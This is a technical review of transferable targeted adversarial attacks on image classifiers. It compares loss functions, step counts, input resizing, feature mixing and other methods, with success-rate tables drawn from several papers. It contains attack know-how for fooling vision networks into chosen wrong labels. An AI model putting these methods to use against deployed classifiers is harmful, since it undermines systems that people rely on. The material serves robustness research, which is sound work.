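*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers one explanation for why different networks make the same mistakes. It argues that photographs contain non-robust features, patterns that help a classifier predict the correct label but can be altered by a small change to the image. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns, so a change that adds a pattern typical of dogs can make several networks label the image "dog".

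Waseda and colleagues extend this account to cases where networks give different wrong labels to the same image. They propose that one altered image can contain patterns typical of both dogs and frogs. A network labels the image "dog" or "frog" depending on which pattern it relies on more. Either label counts as a success for an untargeted attack, but at most one does for a targeted attack.

To test this, they altered CIFAR-10 training pictures so that ResNet-18 would give each picture one random label and VGG-16 would give it another. This worked on over 90% of them. They then trained new networks on the altered pictures, using one of the two sets of random labels as the correct answers. The labels had no connection with the visible objects, so the new networks could only learn from patterns in the changes.

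The new networks trained on the labels meant for ResNet-18 correctly labelled 51% to 54% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing. A new VGG-16 trained on the labels meant for VGG-16 reached 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 trained on them reached only 10.2%. Waseda and colleagues count every result as better than chance, though 10.2% is barely above it. Most of the results support the idea that a single image can hold patterns for two classes, but the 10.2% result suggests that ResNet-18 could not learn to use VGG-16's patterns.

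They also made targeted images that had to work on both ResNet-18 and a DenseNet, reasoning that these would contain only patterns that both networks use. Out of 5,000 images tested on VGG-16, same mistakes rose from 426 to 842 and different mistakes fell from 250 to 216. But the number of images that fooled ResNet-18 itself also fell, from 4,586 to 3,012.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how general these patterns are. It finds that non-robust features are useful only to networks with the same type of training, and that adversarial images transfer poorly between networks with different types, such as those that learn from labels and those that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. These results weaken the claim that the patterns are simply a property of the data, but they matter less for the gap, because nearly all the transfer experiments above use networks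 that learned from labels.

### Easy and hard targets

Since errors tend to fall on a few classes, the targeted success rate should depend heavily on which class the attacker picks. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes for each photograph by a network's confidence in them, then targeted classes of different ranks. Their best attack alters a picture until its features inside the source model statistically resemble those of a picture from the target class. They used DenseNet-121 to make adversarial images from 5,000 photographs that were correctly classified before alteration, with an l-infinity limit of about 18 levels, and tested them on ResNet-50.

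| Rank of target class | Success, all images | Success, images that reached the target on the source |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 38.0% | 44.9% |
| 10th | 21.1% | 26.0% |
| 100th | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| 500th | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| 1000th | 1.7% | 2.2% |

Attacks succeeded about 22 times as often for the second-ranked class as for the last. Failures on the source model do not explain the decline, because the last column excludes them and falls almost as steeply. The result fits the margin argument, in which low-ranked classes start further behind.

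A high success rate on second-ranked targets can come partly from untargeted errors that happen to land on the target class. In Ozbulak and colleagues' data, the second- and third-ranked classes received 59.6% of all transferred errors. If the second-ranked class received at least half of those errors, an untargeted attack that fooled the victim 80% of the time would hit a second-ranked target about 24% of the time or more. Low-ranked targets are a better test of whether an attack can steer the victim toward a chosen class, because an untargeted attack would almost never hit them.

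Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, added low-ranked targets to their tests, arguing that easy tests can be misleading about which attacks are stronger. Commonly used targets are already fairly hard. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that networks' initial confidence in the target classes of NeurIPS17, a standard benchmark, is close to zero, compared with an average of 0.08 for the second-ranked class.

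The same paper reports an attack on a DenseNet-121 victim that used several source models and feedback from the victim. When the target was the second-ranked class, the attack succeeded on all 100 photographs, with an average of 1.02 queries and never more than two. It must therefore have succeeded on about 98 of them with the first query, before the attacker had any feedback. When the target was the lowest-ranked class, it succeeded on 97% and needed 2.2 queries on average. A strong enough attack can reach even the hardest targets, although an attack that uses feedback no longer relies on transfer alone.

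Without feedback, random targets remain difficult on some newer networks. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), a standard targeted attack had average success rates of 0.6% to 2.8% on three vision transformers, and an improved version reached 1.0% to 7.7%.

Some classes are hard to target whatever the starting image. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested a targeted attack built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against five networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The attack succeeded 85% to 96% of the time when the target was "bicycle", but only 15% to 27% when it was "road". The paper's explanation is that networks recognise some classes by colour or other broad features that a small change cannot easily reproduce.

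The success of a targeted attack also depends on the class of the starting picture. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...*, describe an attack whose source model had no "snake" class, so the attacker aimed at "lizard" to try to make victim models predict "snake". The victim models classified 84% of monkey pictures and 32% of clothing pictures as "snake". Monkeys were not the best starting point for every target, so the difficulty depends on the pair of classes. An average over random targets can therefore hide success rates that differ severalfold between pairs.

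An attacker can also target several labels at once. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) tested an attack that tried to make a CIFAR-10 network rank k chosen labels highest in a set order, for instance "car", then "bird", then "frog", under an l-infinity limit of about 8 levels. With k = 1, which is an ordinary targeted attack, the success rate on a victim model was above 30%. As k increased, this rate fell towards 10%, the level the paper gives for a random model, while success on the source model stayed above 95%.

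## Experiments on the loss function and the number of steps

Early targeted attacks reused the loss function and number of steps from untargeted attacks. If these were poorly suited to targeted attacks, part of the measured gap in transferability between the two reflects weak targeted attacks. Since 2020, several groups have changed the loss and the step count while keeping the networks and the l-infinity budget fixed. This closed much of the gap for some pairs of networks but had little effect for others.

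### The gradient of the targeted loss

The usual targeted loss is the cross-entropy −log pₜ, where pₜ is the source model's probability for the target class. Substituting the softmax formula gives

L = −zₜ + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Raising the target's logit slightly lowers L at the rate 1 − pₜ, and raising another class's logit increases L at the rate pᵢ. The gradient with respect to the image is therefore

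∇L = −(1 − pₜ)∇zₜ + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where the sum covers every class except the target. The probabilities in that sum add up to 1 − pₜ, so the same gradient can be written as

∇L = −(1 − pₜ)(∇zₜ − Σ wᵢ∇zᵢ), with wᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pₜ)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1, so a step against this gradient raises the target's logit relative to a weighted average of the other logits, in which the most probable classes have the largest weights.

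The factor 1 − pₜ shrinks quickly as the attack succeeds. With only one serious rival to the target, it depends on the target's lead over that rival as follows:

| Target's lead in logits | pₜ | 1 − pₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

An untargeted attack uses the same formula with the opposite sign and the true label in place of the target. At first the source model is confident in the true label, so the factor is small. It grows towards 1 as the attack succeeds.

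### Whether shrinking gradients matter

A shrinking gradient does not by itself explain poor targeted transfer, although Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) blamed it in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* and later papers usually call it the vanishing gradient problem. Attacks under an l-infinity limit normally step by the sign of the gradient, and multiplying a gradient by 0.000045 does not change its signs. The standard momentum method also divides each gradient by its l1 norm, so the size is removed twice. If the gradient shrank without changing direction, the attack would produce exactly the same image.

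Rounding could stop an attack altogether, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds pₜ to exactly 1 only when the lead reaches about 17.

Cross-entropy can still affect a sign-based attack in two ways. One is by changing the direction of the gradient, because the weights wᵢ change as the attack proceeds. If the target leads "wolf" by 10, "fox" by 12 and each of the other 997 classes by 20, "wolf" has 85% of the weight, "fox" 11% and the rest together 4%, so the attack mainly increases the target's lead over "wolf".

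The other is through the weight of past steps, if the attack leaves out the normalisation. A gradient computed when the target was level with its rival would then count about 11,000 times as much as a similar gradient computed at a lead of 10. If the momentum never decayed, the attack would keep moving in the direction of its early steps, whatever the later gradients were.

### Poincaré distance and triplet loss

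Li and colleagues found that successive updates in a 20-step targeted attack became very similar towards the end, even with normalised momentum, and called this "noise curing". They also objected that normalisation gives a weak gradient as much influence as a strong one. To address these problems, they proposed a loss whose gradient should grow as the image approaches the target. Their published algorithm also omits the normalisation, so stronger gradients have more influence.

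The loss rescales the source model's logits so that their absolute values add up to 1, and treats the result as a point u inside a ball of radius 1. The target class is a point v just inside the surface. The Poincaré distance between them is

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Distances of this kind grow without limit near the surface, so the gradient should grow there too. With 1,000 classes, however, u may never get close to the surface. If the target's logit is 20 and the others have an average size of 2, u is only about 0.03 from the centre, where the distance changes at a nearly constant rate. Li and colleagues measured mild growth in the gradient, averaged over ten images, but it may have a different cause.

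Po+Trip combines the Poincaré loss with a triplet loss, which pushes the logits away from the true label as well as towards the target. The tests used 1,000 photographs, a limit of 16 levels and 20 steps. Each attacked five Inception and ResNet networks at once and used a sixth as the victim. With random resizing of the image, the average targeted success rate on the victims was 29.1% for cross-entropy, 35.9% for the Poincaré loss and 38.0% for Po+Trip.

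The success rate on the five source models also rose, from 81.2% to 88.2%. The cross-entropy attack had failed on nearly a fifth of images even against the models whose gradients it used, so it was far from converged after 20 steps.

The Poincaré loss on its own raised the targeted success rate but lowered the untargeted rate on the same set of images, because the victim model assigned the target class to more images but also gave more images their true label. The triplet loss reduced the number that kept their true label.

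### The logit loss and 300 steps

Zhao and colleagues argued in 2021 that targeted attacks had mostly been stopped too early. Earlier studies typically allowed at most 20 steps, as untargeted studies did. They also proposed a simpler loss:

L = −zₜ

Its gradient is −∇zₜ throughout the attack. The other logits play no part, and nothing shrinks as the source model becomes confident.

The experiments used 1,000 photographs with preassigned target classes, an l-infinity limit of 16 levels and steps of 2 levels. Every loss was tested with momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. The table gives targeted success rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps, and its last row gives the average over all 12 ordered pairs of the four networks.

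| Source → victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6% | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7% | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4% | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4% | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1% | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9% | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4% | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7% | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7% |
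| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.6% | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.5% | 3.3 / 8.7 / 11.2% |
| Average of 12 pairs | 6.1 / 9.1 / 9.9% | 5.9 / 10.7 / 10.8% | 8.3 / 19.7 / 22.7% |

On average, switching to the logit loss at 20 steps adds only about 2 percentage points, and running cross-entropy for 300 steps adds only about 4. Using the logit loss for 300 steps adds nearly 17.

On DenseNet-121, these two changes removed a large part of the gap between the untargeted and targeted success rates. An untargeted rate cannot exceed 100%, so a targeted rate of 72.5% leaves a gap of at most 27.5 points, whereas a rate of 26.9% would allow a gap of up to 73.1 points. Against Inception v3, the targeted rate was still below 10% after 300 steps. Either stopping early was not the main obstacle for this network, or the logit loss is still a poor way to attack it.

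Running all 300 steps took about three seconds per image on a single Nvidia P100 graphics card, so there was little practical reason to stop at 20.

#### Po+Trip with enough steps

Zhao and colleagues also ran the same type of test as Li and colleagues, with five source networks and a similar sixth network as the victim. After 20 steps, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6%. After 100 steps, cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4%, and the logit loss reached 88.1%. The apparent advantage of Po+Trip came from comparing the attacks before they had converged. With enough steps, the choice of loss made little difference in this test, probably because the source networks were so similar to the victim.

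Zhao and colleagues think Po+Trip overshoots because its growing gradients make its steps too large. This has the same problem as the vanishing gradient explanation, since a sign step has the same length whatever the size of the gradient. In their tests, changing the step size made little difference for any of the losses. Growing gradients could, however, do harm through unnormalised momentum, which would give the latest steps too much weight.

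#### A loss that does not shrink but still does worse

A loss by Carlini and Wagner is a better test of whether gradient size is the problem. It raises the target's logit relative to the highest other logit, and its gradient does not shrink as pₜ approaches 1. If shrinking were the whole problem, this loss should do about as well as the logit loss, but it was consistently worse in Zhao and colleagues' tests. In an earlier draft, they reported an average shortfall of 20% with ResNet-50 as the source. They suggest that pushing down other classes interferes with raising the target.

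The direction in which each loss pushes the image may explain this result. Once the source model is confident, cross-entropy also acts mainly against the highest-ranked competing classes, so the two directions are similar.

#### Near and distant targets

Cross-entropy did better than the logit loss when the target was the class that a network ranked second on the original photograph, succeeding on 89.9% of images compared with 83.8%. For the lowest-ranked class, the logit loss did better, succeeding on 52.8% compared with 25.1%. As the target's rank dropped, the success rate fell less sharply with the logit loss than with Gao and colleagues' feature-based attack, though the networks and settings differed.

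One possible reason is that the logit loss builds up features of the target class that depend little on the photograph. Zhao and colleagues optimised a single change for each class on a plain grey image, then added it to all 1,000 photographs. Changes made for VGG-16 with the logit loss produced the target class 65.9% of the time on average, compared with 20.1% for cross-entropy. When they removed the limit on the size of the change, the results looked like objects of the target class.

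Adversarial images made with cross-entropy can transfer better if they are fine-tuned after the main attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) measured a cross-entropy success rate of 44.9% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, close to Zhao and colleagues' 42.6%. Fine-tuning raised the rate to 66.3%. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, it raised the rate from 11.3% to 50.3%. The gains were generally smaller for attacks that already transferred well.

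### Margins and temperature

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked the source model's logits during these attacks, averaged over 50 images made on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's logit and its lead over competing classes rose sharply in the first few steps. The lead then levelled off at around 10, and the logits of the target and competing classes fell together. With the logit loss, the target's logit and its lead both kept rising, although the logits of competing classes rose too.

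A large lead for the target class on the source model should help transfer, because the target class can lose some of that lead on the victim model and still rank first. To keep the lead growing, Weng and colleagues divided all the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 5, a lead of 10 has the same effect on the probabilities as a lead of 2 without the division.

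They used the same budget and step size as Zhao and colleagues, built on their code, and averaged five runs. These are the targeted success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 (usual) | 27.0% | 40.2% | 42.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 34.2% | 62.8% | 67.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 33.3% | 69.9% | 77.8% |
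| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 30.4% | 65.6% | 74.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 30.0% | 64.7% | 72.3% |
| Logit loss | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% |

Dividing the logits by 5 was enough to make cross-entropy outperform the logit loss on this pair, so cross-entropy can still work for targeted attacks.

The row for T = 100 is almost the same as the row for the logit loss, and Weng and colleagues explain why. At a very high temperature, all the probabilities are close to 1/m, where m is the number of classes, so the gradient is roughly

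−(1/T)(∇zₜ − average of all ∇zᵢ)

In the networks considered, the last layer's weights sum to nearly zero over all classes. The average logit gradient is therefore close to zero, which leaves a gradient of −∇zₜ / T. This is the logit loss's gradient divided by 100, and the sign step removes that factor. The two success rates, 72.3% and 71.8%, are good evidence that a small gradient does no harm in itself.

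Temperature does change the direction. In the earlier example, where the target led "wolf" by 10, "fox" by 12 and the other classes by 20, "wolf" had 85% of the weight at T = 1. At T = 5 it has 0.7% and the 997 distant classes share nearly 99%, so the attack no longer concentrates on one rival. This probably helps because the target's strongest rival on the victim may be a different class, and a slightly larger lead over "wolf" on the source would then achieve nothing.

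A higher temperature also makes the gradient shrink more slowly during the attack, which would matter if the momentum was not normalised. The formula in Zhao and colleagues' paper includes the normalisation. If their code and Weng and colleagues' code both followed it, only the gradient's direction can explain the difference between the losses. Running cross-entropy for 300 steps with and without the normalisation would settle the question.

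#### Two other ways to calibrate the logits

The temperature has to be chosen by hand, so Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the current difference between the two highest ones. Once the target has the highest logit, its rescaled logit is always 1 above the second highest, so pₜ cannot exceed 73%. This method reached a success rate of 76.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

A third version reduces the angle between the network's final features and the weights of the target class. It reached 77.2% on the same pair, and 82.4% when combined with T = 5. But with VGG-16 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the victim, it succeeded only 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for T = 5 and 13.9% for the logit loss. The best loss evidently depends on the source model, and Weng and colleagues do not explain the failure on VGG-16.

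None of these losses made Inception v3 an easy victim. The best result from ResNet-50 was 13.1%.

### A logit attack that fails on its own source model

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues has much less favourable results for the logit loss. It also used ResNet-50 as the source, with a budget of 16 levels and 300 steps. Wang, Ge and colleagues call Weng and colleagues' method "Logit Margin".

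| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Seven ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 5.0% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Logit Margin | 56.5% | 21.9% | 20.9% | 14.4% |

In 2021, the logit loss had a success rate of 62.7% on VGG-16. Here its success rate was lower than that even on the source network, whose gradients the attack used. In their earlier draft, Zhao and colleagues described cross-entropy and the logit loss as "equally perfect" on the source network.

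Newer pretrained weights could be responsible. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend the recent, more robust ResNet weights, which were trained with stronger data augmentation, and they presumably used these weights themselves. Their untargeted results are consistent with this. One-step FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 source on 49.2% of images but VGG-16 on 54.6%, and an attack usually does at least as well on the network used to compute its gradients.

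But with the same source, budget and number of steps, Po+Trip produced the target class on every image, so the source's robustness alone cannot explain the 57.2%.

The new weights may instead be a bad match for the logit loss. That loss does not stop other logits from rising, and Weng and colleagues saw them rise even on older networks. If changes that raise the target's logit on the newer ResNet-50 raise some other logits just as fast, the target's logit could become very high without becoming the highest. Po+Trip avoids this because it compares the target with the other classes. The low figure for Logit Margin fits this explanation only if the benchmark used a version that behaves like the logit loss, such as one with a high temperature.

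Other differences between the experiments probably affected transfer. The benchmark's default for attacks of this type is momentum alone. Leaving out random resizing would hurt transfer considerably, but it should make success on the source easier, so it cannot explain the 57.2%. Using steps of 1.6 levels instead of 2 should hardly matter, because step size had little effect on the attacks in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

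Inception v3 classified 19.4% of the logit images as the target class, about twice the 2021 rate, while the rate on VGG-16 fell by nearly two thirds. A weaker attack alone would have lowered both rates. The benchmark used images 224 pixels on a side, whereas Zhao and colleagues used 299, and the smaller size may have made Inception v3 easier to fool. Newer weights are a plausible part of the explanation, but nobody has isolated their effect. Running the 2021 code on the old and new ResNet-50 weights, and recording the target's lead on the source each time, would isolate it.

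An attack's success on the source model is a poor predictor of how well it transfers. Po+Trip succeeded on every image on the source model, ResNet-50, but rarely transferred to other models. The logit attack failed on 43% of images on the source model, yet it transferred more than twice as often as Po+Trip.

### Why extra steps help targeted attacks more

Extra steps often make plain untargeted attacks transfer less well, as Dong and colleagues found when comparing FGSM with I-FGSM. The 2026 benchmark also found that FGSM did better than ten-step I-FGSM on all seven ordinary victim models, including VGG-16, where the results were 54.6% and 36.5%.

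The gradient formula suggests a reason. Once an untargeted attack has made the source model give some wrong label k with high probability, its gradient is close to ∇zₖ − ∇z_y, where y is the true label. Further steps then act like a targeted attack toward k, but victim models often make a different mistake. The untargeted attack only needs a victim to stop giving the true label, and the first large step may already have achieved that, since the boundary of the true class's region is fairly similar across networks.

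After one step, a targeted attack rarely makes even the source network predict the target class. It needs many steps to give the target class the highest score, and more to widen the margin over the other classes enough for the attack to transfer to another network.

Targeted attacks can also overfit to the source network. With VGG-16 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the victim, the success rate with cross-entropy loss in Zhao and colleagues' tests fell from 0.5% after 20 steps to 0.1% after 300, while the rate with logit loss rose from 3.6% to 13.2%. The cross-entropy rates are so low that the fall could be chance, but the extra steps clearly did not help. Extra steps help only if the later gradients still move the image toward the target class on other networks. Random resizing seems to be important here because it changes the image at every step, which makes it harder to exploit quirks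 of the source. Resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the untargeted and targeted success rates over 300 steps with cross-entropy. The untargeted attacks converged quickly, while the targeted ones took far longer. Comparing them after only 10 or 20 steps therefore exaggerates the gap, because the untargeted attacks are already near their best success rate and the targeted attacks are still well below theirs.

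## Experiments with varied inputs, mixed features, generators and several source models

Changing the image at random before each step does more for targeted transfer than changing the loss. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, ran 300-step targeted attacks with several loss functions. Success rates on other networks were near zero for every loss without the random changes and rose substantially with them. The choice of loss then made only a small difference.

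Other attacks vary the features inside the source network, the photographs used to train the attack, or the source network itself. In each case the attacker looks for a perturbation (the change added to the image) that works under many variations, because such a perturbation should rely less on the quirks of one source model.

### Why variation should help

Let fᵥ be the source model under variation v, for example with the image resized. With K variations, a targeted attack lowers the average loss

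(1/K) Σ L(fᵥ(x + δ), t)

where δ is the perturbation and t the target class. Suppose the gradient under each variation is s + qᵥ, where s is a part that other networks share and qᵥ is a quirk. If the quirks are ten times as long as s and point in unrelated directions, a single gradient has a cosine of only about 0.1 with s. Averaging 25 gradients shrinks the quirks to twice the length of s and raises the cosine to 0.45. With 100 gradients it is 0.71. An iterative attack gets much of this averaging at no extra cost by drawing a new variation at every step.

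Averaging gradients over resized copies of one image reduces only the model-specific effects that change with size. A feature that only the source model has learned to use affects the gradient at every size, and only adding other source models can reduce its influence.

This argument doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, so variation should help untargeted attacks too. Under the linear account, targeted attacks may have more to gain, because an untargeted attack can often cross the nearest boundary even with a poorly aligned gradient.

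### Random resizing and gradient smoothing

Many of the attacks above use random resizing and padding, known as diverse inputs (DI). In a common setting, DI enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to at most 330 pixels in 70% of the attack's steps.

The translation-invariant method, or TI, aims to make a perturbation work when the image shifts slightly. Averaging gradients over many shifted copies would take one calculation per copy. If shifting the image simply shifts the gradient, however, the average equals the original gradient blurred by a small kernel W:

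average gradient ≈ W ∗ ∇L

TI therefore computes one gradient and blurs it. Neighbouring pixels then tend to get the same sign, which makes the perturbation coarser.

In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, adding DI to a momentum attack raised the average untargeted success rate on the seven ordinary victim models from 34.3% to 50.9%. Adding TI instead lowered it to 31.1%, but TI helped against some defences. On a system that cleans images with a diffusion model, TI raised the untargeted rate from 13.3% to 32.3%, while DI raised it to 19.9%.

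The pattern for targeted attacks is similar. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) perturbed nearly 50,000 photographs towards each of ten target classes, with a limit of 16 levels. With ResNet-50 as the source, DI raised the average targeted success rate on four other networks from 2.9% to 12.4%, but adding TI cut the rate to 1.5%. They used the default settings of the earlier attacks, so the TI kernel may have been too wide for targeted attacks. Many later targeted attacks include TI with a kernel of only 5 by 5 pixels.

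DI multiplied the targeted rate by about four and the untargeted rate by 1.5, but it added fewer percentage points to the targeted rate. The two results come from different studies, so they are not enough to establish whether DI helps targeted or untargeted attacks more.

#### Stronger changes of scale

Designers of untargeted attacks originally used mild transformations so that the source model's loss would barely change. Peng and colleagues argue that targeted attacks need stronger ones. They found that rescaling alone, without DI's padding, beat DI, and that a wider range of sizes worked even better. They suggest that different sizes bring out different objects and textures in the same photograph, so the attack has to override all of them. In their example, ResNet-50's confidence that a picture shows a vase varies greatly with the picture's size.

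The full method, S4ST, adds other transformations and rescales separate blocks of the image. It reached an average targeted success rate of 79.8%, about 20 percentage points higher than that of the block-shuffling attack BSR, and took 0.41 seconds per image.

It is less clear that strong transformations suit targeted attacks better than untargeted ones. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, suggest that strong transformations make the gradient of an untargeted attack fluctuate too much, because the attack has no fixed class to aim for. But BSR, the warping attack DeCoWA and other strong transformations also rank at the top of the untargeted tables of Wang, Ge and colleagues. These methods average several gradients per step, which presumably reduces the fluctuations.

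### Perturbations that work on any part of the picture

Some perturbations are universal, meaning that they produce the same label when added to many different photographs. Wei and colleagues tested whether universal perturbations also transfer better between networks. They made targeted perturbations on DenseNet-121, added each one to all the other test photographs, and counted how often DenseNet-121 gave the target class. Perturbations made with DI, TI and momentum worked on more photographs than those made with plain I-FGSM, and are also known to transfer better. This comparison covers only two attacks, so it is weak evidence for a general link, but it led to a method that works.

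Their self-universality attack, SU, needs no extra photographs. It takes a random crop covering a tenth of the picture, enlarges it to full size, and adds the same perturbation to the crop c and the whole picture x. It then lowers

L(f(x + δ), t) + L(f(c + δ), t) − λ·cos(F(x + δ), F(c + δ))

where F gives the features in a middle layer of the source model and λ is a small weight. The last term rewards perturbations that produce similar features in both pictures, whatever those pictures show.

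With ResNet-50 as the source and cross-entropy as the loss, SU raised the targeted success rate after 300 steps from 44.3% to 54.2% on DenseNet-121 and from 29.4% to 45.4% on VGG-16. With the logit loss, it gained only about 4 points on each model. Because SU converges slowly, it did much worse after 20 steps than the attack without it, at 6.2% against 27.1% on DenseNet-121.

Averaged over four source models, the extra crop alone raised the success rate only from 9.8% to 10.9%, and adding the feature term raised it to 15.6%. Cropping from the centre, where the main object usually is, worked about as well as cropping from a corner. Both results suggest that the attack succeeds more often when the perturbation's features dominate those of the photograph.

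In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, SU produced the target class for every image on the source model but for only 5.4% of images on the seven ordinary victims. They attribute this to overfitting. However, Wei and colleagues always combined SU with DI, which resizes the images, and the benchmark apparently left out this resizing, which may explain much of the difference.

#### Planting the target everywhere

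*Everywhere Attack* offers a spatial explanation for the gap. According to the paper, different networks recognize the true object from similar parts of a picture, so disturbing those parts causes errors on many networks. A targeted attack tends to build its evidence for the target class in one place, but a victim network may respond to that class somewhere else. In one example, an attack on VGG-16 placed evidence for "marmoset" in the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50's heat map for that class peaked in the lower right of the picture.

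The remedy is to build evidence for the target class in many parts of the image. At each step, the attack divides the image into 16 blocks and picks nine at random. It makes nine pictures, each showing one of these blocks in its original position on a plain background. It then lowers the targeted loss on these pictures and the whole image together, so each block has to produce the target class on its own.

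The table gives targeted success rates after 200 steps, without and with this scheme.

| Source → victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 44.9% → 62.3% | 70.0% → 78.5% |
| ResNet-50 → Swin | 5.2% → 19.0% | 13.4% → 28.8% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 3.9% → 14.1% | 9.1% → 22.3% |
| VGG-16 → average of four | 0.2% → 10.2% | 7.7% → 15.2% |
| Inception v3 → average of four | 1.5% → 6.0% | 2.1% → 8.4% |

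For ResNet-50 with the logit loss, the gain was larger on Swin and Inception v3 than on DenseNet-121, which was already an easy victim.

The comparison runs both attacks for the same number of steps, but the scheme uses more computation because it processes ten pictures per step instead of one. Ten randomly resized copies of the whole image would be a fairer control.

The evidence for the spatial explanation is weaker than the evidence that the method works. Across 200 images made on VGG-16, the scheme raised the share of ResNet-50's heat map covered by VGG-16's from 38% to 65%. But a source map with several hot spots will cover more of any other map by chance alone. Also, when an attack fails, the victim model responds weakly to the target class across the whole image, so the location of its hottest spot may mean little. Stronger evidence would be a finding that, among images made by the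 same attack, those with better coverage transfer more often.

### Mixing clean features into the source model

In *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023) vary the source model's internal features instead of its input. They reason that an attack may rely heavily on a few features that work on the source but that a victim model hardly uses. Their method, clean feature mixup (CFM), randomly disturbs features during the attack so that an attack relying on only a few is more likely to fail.

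The attack first runs a batch of unaltered photographs through the source model and stores their features. At each later step, every selected layer has a 10% chance of mixing stored features into the current ones:

f′ = (1 − α)f + αf_clean

The mixing weight α is a random number between 0 and 0.75, chosen separately for each channel (values that detect one kind of pattern). The clean features may come from the same photograph, which pulls the network back towards the true label, or from another photograph in the batch, which pulls it towards a different class.

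Suppose that each of four channels is independently equally likely to keep all of the attack's change or only a quarter of it, and that the model predicts the target class if at least 3 units of change remain in total. An attack that puts 8 units into one channel fails half the time, while one that puts 2 units into each channel fails only when all four keep only a quarter, about 6% of the time. The mixing therefore favours attacks that spread their effect over many features.

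Byun and colleagues used the logit loss, 300 steps and a limit of 16 levels. Their baseline was RDI, a version of DI that shrinks the enlarged image back to its original size. The table gives average targeted success rates on networks other than the source.

| Source → victims | DI | RDI | RDI with CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → nine convolutional networks | 30.9% | 44.0% | 72.0% |
| Inception v3 → nine convolutional networks | 3.1% | 4.9% | 32.9% |
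| ResNet-50 → five transformers | 1.4% | 5.7% | 21.8% |

CFM needs only one extra pass to store the features, so more computation does not explain its gain. It took 3.72 seconds per image, compared with 3.29 for RDI. An attack that mixes whole images at the pixel level took 9.73 seconds and had a success rate of only 53.5% on the nine convolutional networks, with ResNet-50 as the source model.

Mixing in only the image's own clean features gave much of the full method's benefit. In a test on ten harder victim models, with a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the source, this version succeeded on 55.7% of images, compared with 61.9% for the full method and 37.0% for pixel-level mixing.

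Mixing features helps untargeted attacks as well as targeted ones. ILPD weakens the attack's effect on a middle layer by mixing in features of the original image. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, its average untargeted success rate on the seven ordinary victim models was 69.7%, about twice that of the plain momentum attack.

#### Fine-tuning in feature space

Feature-space fine-tuning takes a finished targeted image and strengthens the middle-layer features that support the target class while weakening those that support the original class. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports that during fine-tuning the image tends to circle the edge of a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the image hardly affect the loss. Averaging the images along this path gives one nearer the middle of the region, and these averaged images transferred better than the last image alone. The victim's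 loss surface differs somewhat from the source's, so an image farther from the edge is presumably more likely to work on both.

Fine-tuning, which can only improve on what it starts with, had an average targeted success rate of 9.2% on the benchmark's seven ordinary victim models, compared with 47.6% for CFM. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) combines clean features with feature perturbations learned during the attack, and also reports better transfer.

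### Training a network to write the perturbation

The attacks described so far optimise each image separately. A generative attack instead trains a network, called the generator, to alter any photograph. Because the generator has to work on thousands of photographs, it cannot depend on the details of one.

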